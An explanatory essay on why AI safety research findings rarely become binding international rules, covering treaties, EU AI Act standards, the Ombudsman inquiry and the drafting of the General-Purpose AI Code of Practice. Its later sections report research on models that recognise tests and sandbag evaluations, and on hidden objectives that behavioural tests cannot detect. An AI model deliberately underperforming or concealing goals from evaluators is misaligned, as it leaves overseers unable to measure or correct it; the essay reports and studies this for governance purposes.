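# The gap between technical AI safety research and binding international commitments

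## How a research finding becomes a binding international rule

AI safety research studies how AI systems fail and how to prevent or contain those failures. Researchers show, for instance, that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions after repeated requests, or that a model recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently than in ordinary use. A technical finding is a documented result of this kind, together with the method that produced it. A binding commitment is a duty that a state has accepted under international law, usually by ratifying a treaty. Very few technical findings about AI have become binding commitments. The translation gap is the difference between what technical research has found about AI failure and what binding international rules require.

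Governments and companies have signed many documents about AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of these initiatives, observes that many of them rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles, and a signatory who ignores such a principle breaks no law.

### Which rules bind whom

Rules about AI sit in layers, and each layer reaches different people.

| Layer | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
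|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States | The states that ratify it |
| National or EU law | Legislatures | Companies, public bodies and individuals within its reach |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies, by consensus | Nobody directly; a law or a contract can give it force |
| Technical specification | Regulators, safety institutes, standards committees or developers | Nobody, until a law, standard or treaty refers to it |
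| Test | Developers, public institutes or outside evaluators | Nobody; it produces evidence |

A treaty reaches an AI company only through the law of some state. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK, the US and the EU signed in 2024, shows how much a treaty can exempt or leave to each state. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, it covers AI in the public sector, lets each state decide how far private companies must comply, and exempts activities that protect national security.

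Laws in turn depend on technical standards. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act does not contain the protocols. The EU relies on standards bodies for much of the technical content of its laws. These bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC in Europe or ISO and IEC worldwide, have committees that agree on rules and guidelines by consensus. A standard that such a body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, the authorities treat a company that follows it as having met the law, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

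A standard is usually much less exact than a technical specification, which states what testers measure, how they measure it, what threshold applies and what evidence is needed. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation is managed. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) points out that this standard and the comparable framework from NIST, the US standards institute, set out what an organisation should do and, by design, leave open how to implement it technically. A developer could fully comply with either one without anybody having measured whether its model helps with a cyberattack. Carnegie Endowment's *Dear (future) members of the (future) AI Office*, an open letter to the EU's future AI regulators, predicted that standards would at first remain procedural, and added that much work at CEN and CENELEC happens only if somebody on the committee pushes for it.

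### The steps from finding to duty

A finding has to go through roughly seven steps before it binds anyone. Other researchers replicate it, experts agree on a measure, someone sets a threshold, someone writes a test procedure, a body takes on the checking, a legal text refers to the measure, threshold and test, and breaches carry a consequence. The order can vary. For example, the EU settled the text of its AI Act before the standards meant to supply the detail existed.

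Replication is left to other laboratories and to AI safety institutes, the state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI. It is harder than in most engineering fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence written for governments by a large group of scientists, notes doubts about whether red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) gives reproducible results. Results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model may use. The number of attempts alone can outweigh all the other factors. If an attack gets past a model's safeguards once in a hundred tries, an attacker with a hundred independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two laboratories could correctly report 1% and 63% for the same model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey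 of how evaluations go wrong, therefore recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance, report it, and tie each result to one version of the model.

Researchers, and later standards committees, have to agree on a measure, and the difficulty is establishing its validity. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares the literatures on AI ethics and AI safety, found that about three quarters of the papers in each were concerned with whether the authority given to safety claims is justified. It quotes Eriksson and colleagues, who object that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they claim to measure. States also disagree politically about what "safety" means. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) described national definitions that reflect different values, with China defining the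 risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security.

Legislators and regulators set thresholds, with advice from scientists. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the provider must then notify the Commission. This threshold is easy to write into law, but it is only a proxy for danger. A threshold for acceptable risk would address the danger more directly but is much harder to set, especially, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for risks with wide effects on society. Research cannot resolve part of this difficulty, because how much risk to accept is a question of values.

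Evaluators and developers write the test procedure, but for some properties nobody yet knows how to write one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain why in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Suppose a rule requires evidence that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that never had one, so clean results are not evidence that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests often suffice for bias, for robustness against specified attacks, and for showing that a model has some capability.

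Someone then has to do the checking. Public institutes, regulators and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can do this if developers give them access. Seth and Sankarapu ranked access on a five-level scale that starts with observing a model's outputs and rises through its documentation to its internal workings. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the level of access that a rule's accepted evidence presupposes and the level that outside verifiers routinely get. They coded 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks in this way. In each of the seven that they discuss closely, verifiers' access fell short for at least one claim. Singapore's testing scheme AI Verify came closest to having no gap, and California's law SB-53 did worst. The coding rests on their own judgement and on the voluntary access agreements of 2024 and 2025, so it is better suited to showing where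 access falls short than to measuring by how much.

More access would help, though perhaps less than its advocates hope. They cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* quotes a warning from Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe may be detecting negation in a sentence when its users believe it detects truthfulness.

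Legislators and treaty negotiators, most of them lawyers, draft the legal text. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes two expert communities working on AI rules, one trained in engineering and focused on how systems fail, the other trained in law and focused on responsibility and rights. Few people belong to both. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and subject to human oversight, but it leaves harmonised standards to settle what a provider should do when the most accurate system is one that humans cannot effectively oversee. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Meanwhile, providers write their own accounts of what compliance means, and these tend to become the working meaning of the law.

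Word choice also matters at this step, because "shall" creates a duty. The voluntary accord on AI that President Trump and six US companies signed in September 2026 used the words "believe" and "should". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of security agreements with companies wrote that any government lawyer would strike those words, since nobody can show that a signatory broke a commitment worded that way.

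Legislatures and courts decide the consequences of breaking a domestic rule, and the other parties decide the consequences of breaching a treaty. Technical research cannot supply these consequences, and they are easily removed in negotiation. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill, would have had third parties determine whether a model was safe and required a way to shut it down. The governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB-53, still addressed catastrophic risk but replaced those provisions with disclosure and incident reporting.

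### The missing tools and the missing staff

Reuel, Soder and colleagues argued in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) that policy was running ahead of the technology it relied on. They compared the technical demands in policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of the art. The AI Act called for training data free of harmful bias, although researchers had no accepted definition of fairness. Both the EU and the US wanted developers to report very large training runs, but no method existed for verifying that a large run was under way. All three jurisdictions demanded some assessment of risk, but no evaluations existed for a wide range of risk scenarios.

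They also complained that government lacked technical staff. They cited 2017 figures, already old at the time, showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went into government and over 65% into the private sector. Their example of the consequences was the Boeing 737 groundings. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the flight-control software implicated in the crashes, so it was classed as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. An AI regulator without technical staff could make the same mistake when choosing priorities, turning them into verifiable requirements, or enforcing them.

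The middle task is called operationalisation, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines as translating principles, legal requirements and governance goals into concrete technical strategies, procedures or standards. Reuel and colleagues also warn that solving every problem they list would not solve AI governance.

Some of this is out of date. Trump revoked the US executive order that supplied many of the examples. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that a later Trump order provides for a government benchmark that could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but does not make any review mandatory. Outside testing has grown, as METR, Apollo Research and the British institute have all extended their voluntary work with developers.

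*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that AI safety institutes were particularly well placed to bring safety work into standards, because they combine technical expertise with a government's authority to bring people together. Since then, Britain has renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US has replaced its own with a body called CAISI. Seth and Sankarapu see these changes as narrowing the institutes' remit.

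Staffing and capacity remain limited in most places. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writers work mainly at Chinese research institutions, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

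In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists made the largest correction to the argument of 2024. The more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They judged the science on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature, with standardisation and adoption as the main constraints, but still placed better evaluations for loss of control near the top of their research priorities.

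### Three explanations

Few research findings become binding international obligations. One possible explanation is that the science is not ready. If so, we would expect findings to stall at the early steps, before anyone has a reliable test, and better research to move them forward.

Another explanation is that laboratories produce usable findings, such as a working test, but no institution with the authority, staff or vocabulary takes them up. Just Security leans toward this explanation, citing underfunded standards bodies as well as the distance between engineers and lawyers. Interviews with the people who write standards bear on it most directly.

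The remaining possibility is that states do not want to be bound. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing and for a UN-backed institution to set standards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported that the leaders of the US, China, Britain and France were not among them and that the text specified no technical thresholds. France then led the Paris statement of November 2026, on common risk management and incident warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that neither the US nor the Chinese government had signed it. Both texts are voluntary, and a government can sign a voluntary text without any agreed test, so immature science poorly explains why some governments did not sign.

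The three are hard to distinguish in practice. A company on a standards committee has an incentive to keep specifications loose, and to outsiders, loose specifications look like a result of immature science. A government that dislikes a proposed treaty can ask for more research, since AI will always have open questions.

### Two designs

Proposals for closing the gap tend to change either the order of the work or who does the drafting. Under the first design, states agree on a technical specification before they accept a duty. The specification sets out what inspectors will measure, how, against what threshold and with what evidence.

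Its supporters draw on arms control. *A key bottleneck for effective AI governance*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the nuclear test-ban treaty would have been impossible without seismic monitoring, though monitoring alone was not enough. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, researchers developed a way to monitor the perimeters and exits of sites before negotiations began, so diplomats could use it when they needed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that agreements without technical means of verification risk the collapse of the regime.

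A precondition risks giving every reluctant state a reason to wait, and it is disputed how far political will decided the test-ban case. With AI, a specification could also be obsolete before the parties have ratified anything, because a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once they have all improved enough to score near the top.

The other design is the drafting working group, a group of experts assigned to write the text of a rule, unlike a scientific panel, which only assesses the state of knowledge for governments. According to an article in Just Security, technical and legal staff should draft each provision together, because when one community writes and the other reviews, the first one's vocabulary tends to stay in the text. The article acknowledges that co-drafting does not fix staff shortages or bad incentives.

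Much depends on who takes part in writing the rule. Developers know their systems best but also have the most to lose from a strict rule. When AI executives offered the G7 a common standards-setting framework in June 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommended accepting it on condition that government and civil society joined the process and that the results were enforceable. Independent scientists are not a complete safeguard either. Chatham House cautioned that some have political biases of their own and that policymakers can co-opt or reframe what they say.

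## AI standards at ISO and the European standards bodies

Many AI laws leave their technical detail to standards bodies, so a standards committee often has to adopt a finding from safety research before it affects what a company must do. ISO and IEC, which write international standards, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. CEN and CENELEC run a joint AI committee for Europe called JTC 21. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain.

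### Making a formal standard

At ISO and IEC, a standard usually begins when a national member proposes it and the committee votes to take it on. A working group of experts then writes a draft. The national delegations comment, and the experts revise the text until there is consensus, which means that no delegation maintains a serious objection, even if some still disagree. The draft then goes to an enquiry, in which each national member consults people in its country with an interest in the standard and casts one vote. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If the enquiry leads to technical changes, the members vote once more on the final text.

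European standards follow much the same path, with a public enquiry and then a formal vote. Once CEN or CENELEC adopts a standard, its members have to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. An agreement between CEN and ISO allows CEN to adopt an international standard in full.

Companies have no vote, but they take part by sending employees to the national bodies, which nominate experts to the working groups and decide how their countries vote.

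### From standard to legal duty

The EU has had a way to give standards legal force since 1985, when it began limiting its product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request and checks the resulting standard against the law before publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's questions and answers on AI standards, once the presumption of conformity applies, an authority that doubts a product that meets the standard must prove that it breaks the law.

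Member states and the European Parliament can still object after publication, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. If the standards bodies do not produce adequate standards, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. The EU's Court of Justice held in James Elliott Construction (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

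Outside the EU, international AI standards gain legal weight mainly through the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Article 2.4 directs members to base their technical regulations on international standards where relevant ones exist. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), point out that the article makes broad exceptions for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and that national rules diverge in practice. The agreement can make national AI rules more alike, but it applies only once a state has decided to regulate. A state with no rule on dangerous AI capabilities does not breach it by ignoring an ISO standard on the subject.

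The European Commission has declined to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international AI standard, for the quality management systems that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had found the standard unsuitable because it has a different overall objective and rests on a different concept of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, in practice on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still neglect the people its system harms.

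### What fifty standards experts reported

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts to learn what international standards can contribute to the governance of advanced AI. The experts included people who write standards, people at rival institutions such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use the standards. Roberts and Ziosi wanted the users' view because insiders have an interest in more standards. One interviewee joked that some standards-makers see every problem as "a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". They relied on interviews partly because standards bodies publish very little about who proposes or drafts a standard, and no public dataset records which companies adopt one.

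They concentrated on standards for fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. With older AI systems that sort people into categories, a tester can compare how often each group is selected. Under the "four-fifths rule" used in the US, a group's selection rate raises suspicion if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. For example, if a recruitment system passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. Language models write text for countless purposes, so there is no single rate to compare. ISO and IEC published a technical specification on treating bias in 2024, but it was not designed specifically for language models. An earlier ISO and IEC technical report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

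Time was one of the main difficulties. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, while developers update their models frequently. Agreeing on a standard is also harder when researchers have not yet settled how to measure the relevant property.

Taking part also takes a lot of time and money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another said that well-paid experts funded by large technology companies spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Those figures are one person's impression, but other interviewees described similar imbalances. Some said that multinational companies place experts on several national committees, which can multiply their influence because each country has one vote. SC 42 has 45 participating and 25 observing countries, and one interviewee called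 AI the most diverse standards work they had known. But richer countries send much larger delegations, and members from the Global South often abstain.

Efforts to bring more people in have also caused problems. Some interviewees complained that newcomers who could not regularly attend meetings reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed.

Some leading AI companies hardly take part. The interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent, which Roberts and Ziosi attribute to the companies' incentives. Internet companies needed common protocols because their products would not connect without them, but a chatbot works without a fairness standard. AI developers have preferred quicker forums such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose guidance can work much like a standard. Companies also face so many overlapping documents that interviewees said they felt overwhelmed, and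 apart from a few such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standards have few adopters.

Ties between the standards bodies and AI safety institutes appeared weak. Two non-governmental groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, have formal liaisons with the ISO/IEC committees. The safety institutes had no relationship as strong, even though they were developing the kind of test specifications the standards lack.

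These interviews support the explanation that usable findings go unused because there is no institution to adopt them. They also show that the explanations overlap. A committee cannot agree on a fairness measure partly because the research is unsettled, and a company that expects no benefit from the standard has little reason to help settle the research questions.

### How far the fairness case carries over

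The findings about the committees should hold for most subjects, though Roberts and Ziosi do not present fairness as representative of all AI standards. A standard on how well AI systems resist misuse for hacking would go through the same stages, take as much of the experts' time and give AI companies as little commercial reason to attend.

Disagreement over values is less of an obstacle to safety standards than to fairness standards. Fairness depends on national law and on what each society considers just. One interviewee said that a system built to the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Countries that disagree about fair hiring may still agree that a chatbot should not help a user make a nerve agent, so a committee could concentrate on how to test for this. Its members would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

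Fairness, however, is an unusually easy case scientifically. Researchers had studied bias in classification systems for years and had developed ways to correct it before language models complicated the problem. A committee working on deception would have far less research to draw on. If Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, the committee would have no valid test to put in a standard, even if its members all agreed.

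Security testing has another problem that fairness testing mostly avoids. If a standard included the test questions, developers could train their models on them, and questions about weapons might help an attacker. A committee could standardise the procedure, but a trusted body would have to keep the questions confidential.

### Europe's standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to produce standards by April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The committee then worked on the standards for about 14 months before the AI Act was published in the Official Journal in July 2024.

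In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The committee missed the April deadline, and in June the Commission issued a revised request with a later one. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat to EU governments, gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the secretariat expected the first mature drafts only at the end of 2025. The committee did not deliver the full set of standards by either date.

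The secretariat attributed the delay to the novelty and complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had joined with no experience drafting standards. The last two reasons match what Roberts and Ziosi heard about international committees.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to speed up their standards work. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. Members would also skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry had a positive result. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

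Skipping the vote matters most to a national member that supports a standard in principle but objects to part of it. Normally it could press for changes after the enquiry and vote against the final text if the drafters ignored it. Under the October decision, the committee would take up its comments only in the next version, and by then companies might have built their procedures around the current one. A similar objection applies to the use of a small drafting group, because working-group members lose influence over the text if they see it only when it is nearly finished. CEN and CENELEC answered that the enquiry remained open to everyone, that the measures were temporary, and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests.

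The first standard followed in 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms the citation and explains that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17. The standard took effect almost 41 months after the Commission's first request, longer than the slowest of ISO's three development tracks.

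EN 18286 covers a company's quality management system, which governs matters such as who approves a design, how staff record their tests and what they do when a product fails after sale. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as suitable for AI providers in any sector. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, welcomed it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) as a way of turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify. But the presumption of conformity extends only to Article 17. European Parliament Research reported in October 2026 that all the other harmonised standards were still in development, so providers had none for accuracy, robustness or human oversight.

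By then, the delay had led legislators to postpone the law's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. That June, the European Parliament and Council (2026) approved an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. In its second recital, the legislators wrote that the "delayed preparation of standards", together with slow preparations by national authorities, had made compliance more burdensome than expected (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation 2026/1744*, 2026). Duties for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

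The EU had not formally made the duties conditional on the standards, but in practice they became so, which gave companies that wanted to postpone the duties a reason to delay the standards. Outsiders can hardly check whether any company has prolonged the technical work, because the committee's minutes are not public.

Much of the research on deception, hacking ability and loss of control concerns general-purpose models, which the AI Act covers in a separate chapter. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. According to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, it chose to test the Code of Practice, a voluntary document for model providers, before starting work on standards. Providers that follow the Code do not gain a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can give.

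### Who should write the detailed tests

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should focus on general processes and well-established, "trailing-edge" matters. Faster institutions, such as safety institutes and industry consortia, would write and update the detailed test specifications, and standards bodies would partner more closely with these institutions.

Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the standards bodies. This happened with the internet, where standards from a newer organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force, won out over ISO's. But internet companies needed standards in order to connect, and AI companies have much weaker reasons to write strict safety rules for themselves. The existing bodies also have experience of certification and of working with governments. Roberts and Ziosi were equally doubtful about making these bodies much faster, since this might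 weaken the consensus procedures that their reputation depends on.

The European experience partly supports them, since the committee finished a management standard first and the more technical ones are late. This support is weaker than it looks, because Article 17 requires a management system, and only a management standard could have met that requirement.

The Commission wants detailed standards from the standards bodies. Under its checklist for harmonised standards, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, others should be able to reproduce the tests, and requirements should apply to the product and its design, not to a company's competence or resources. A committee that kept to general processes would struggle to meet these criteria for robustness or accuracy. The EU would then have to accept less detailed harmonised standards or find another way to give outside specifications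 legal weight.

A standard could refer to a test method maintained by a safety institute. If it names a fixed version, the method goes out of date with the standard. If it always refers to the latest version, the institute can change what counts as compliance without a vote by the members or a review by the Commission. If an industry consortium maintained the method instead, the regulated companies would gain that power.

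A company that dislikes a particular test can also argue that the science is not settled and that the test does not belong in a standard yet. The division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose is probably still the best available for test methods, given how quickly models change. For it to work in law, a public authority would need to decide when a method is good enough and approve each update.

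### Faster drafts and a seat for safety institutes

ISO and IEC can already save time by fast-tracking a document or by letting an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval as a "publicly available specification". A safety institute could in principle submit a test method this second way. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these procedures are still slow compared with AI development and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own preferences adopted.

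The US standards institute NIST has tried to do more of the work before the formal process begins. In its "zero drafts" project, it collects views from a wide range of people and prepares a preliminary text, which a standards committee then uses as a starting point. Contributors do not have to join a national delegation or attend years of meetings. The committee's own stages take as long as before, though a better first text may leave less to argue about. Some civil-society interviewees were sceptical because they believed that only full participation brings real influence. Whoever edits a zero draft also has an advantage, since committees tend to amend the text they are given rather than start again.

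As *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argued, the institutes could bring test results and technical staff into this work. An institute can join through its national delegation or seek a liaison like that of MLCommons. The Commission's role in JTC 21 gives some idea of what a participant can achieve without a vote. Seven of its officials, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation, are registered as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out defects early, but they do not draft. The work still fell behind schedule. Safety institutes would probably contribute more if their staff drafted test procedures, though this would leave them less time to test models.

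Roberts and Ziosi also recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South. The EU already pays for some participation. On average, the Commission gives ANEC €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for work on all kinds of standards. A separate programme, StandICT, has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 experts in digital standards, or roughly €7,800 each. That may pay for travel and some working time, but it would not be enough for anyone to participate as much as a full-time company expert.

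### Speed, consensus and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Supporters of faster standards can point to the postponed duties. Until December 2027, people assessed by an AI system for a job or a school place will go without protections that legislators approved in 2024, in large part because standards are missing. Supporters of consensus reply that a rushed standard can do harm for years. Since a cited standard is part of EU law, any company that followed a weak requirement would be protected, and the authorities would have to prove that following it was not enough.

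In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting at JTC 21 and that the public could not see who was involved. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September, according to the public case file, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025).

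The Commission replied in February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right of access to the law does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the standards. The Commission also could not supply the affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. In their code of conduct, the organisations also ask participants not to reveal who said what, beyond what the official minutes contain.

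On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argued that industry has the necessary expertise and will be the main user of the standards. But even as a minority, company experts could do most of the writing if they can work full-time on a draft while others manage a few hours a week. Some "independent" experts may also be consultants, which is why the complaint asked for their clients' names.

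The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied, and in April 2026 she asked for a meeting with Commission staff. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She also asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies. In November she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

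Openness and speed conflict less than the dispute suggests. The interviews and the European secretariat both indicate that adding participants slows a committee down, but publishing affiliations and minutes takes little time. Publication would also partly answer the objection to the small drafting group of October 2025, because members who cannot write the text themselves have more reason to know who is writing it. The Commission's standardisation requests already require CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on who takes part. If the Commission also has the power to require publication, it could include that requirement in any request for standards on general-purpose models.

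## The EU Code of Practice and its drafting working groups

Providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice until the EU has harmonised standards for these models. Independent experts wrote the Code with comments from industry, academics, civil society and governments. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The Code is the most extensive test so far of having expert working groups draft AI rules. Drafting it took about nine months, whereas the first harmonised standard under the Act took almost 41.

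### Who wrote the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which was due by 2 May 2025.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, called for participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 attended the opening meeting that September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it technically, and how companies should govern it.

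The AI Office appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs, selecting them for expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. Nine were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Two others had studied the translation gap. Marta Ziosi co-wrote the interview study of standards experts, and Anka Reuel led the 2024 research on the technical tools that AI policy lacked.

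The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each one, participants could comment in writing or at online meetings, where they also questioned the chairs and answered polls. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that 427 of these submissions responded to an initial consultation, 354 to the first draft and 336 to the second.

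Most participants were therefore reviewers, and the 13 experts did the drafting. The work went quickly largely because the chairs could hear an objection and reject it, whereas a standards committee has to reach consensus. The arrangement also made the result depend heavily on who chose the chairs. That was the AI Office, which would later enforce the law.

Model providers had more access to the chairs than other participants did. As the Code's main addressees, they were invited to separate workshops in every round, beginning in October 2024. The European Commission promised all participants the minutes in its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs did not announce extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models until the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code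 of Practice published* (2025). By then the providers were about to have their fourth round. Drafters need to hear from the people who run the tests, but the earlier workshops gave providers a chance to influence the structure of the text while it was still easy to change.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have found that AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. For example, a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a test of its hacking ability, and the result would understate how much it could help an attacker. Evaluators can also underestimate a model by accident, perhaps by giving it too little time or too few tools. Drawing out everything a model can do is called elicitation.

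The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed "situational awareness" as a dangerous capability, but its passage on elicitation dealt only with underestimating capabilities in general. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) dropped situational awareness from the list and mentioned sandbagging in the passage on elicitation. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), listed a model's ability to know if it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk and kept sandbagging in the rules for evaluators.

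| Text | What it required of providers |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Use the best available elicitation, so as not to underestimate a model's capabilities |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Also strive to use methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging or strategic deception |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Explain to the AI Office how they elicited capabilities in each evaluation, and leave a safety margin for what they may have missed |
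| Final text, July 2025 | Use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of deception during evaluations |

Under the second draft, a provider only had to "strive" to use elicitation techniques, so it could fail to use them without breaking its commitment. The final text requires the provider to use such techniques, including giving the model more computing time, giving it better tools and fine-tuning it (training it further for the test). The provider must also be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model.

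Under the final text, evaluators should, where appropriate, have access to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the version with the fewest safeguards. This partly answers Seth and Sankarapu's objection that behaviour alone cannot reveal a hidden objective, but it depends on evaluators being able to interpret the activations, which is still a research problem.

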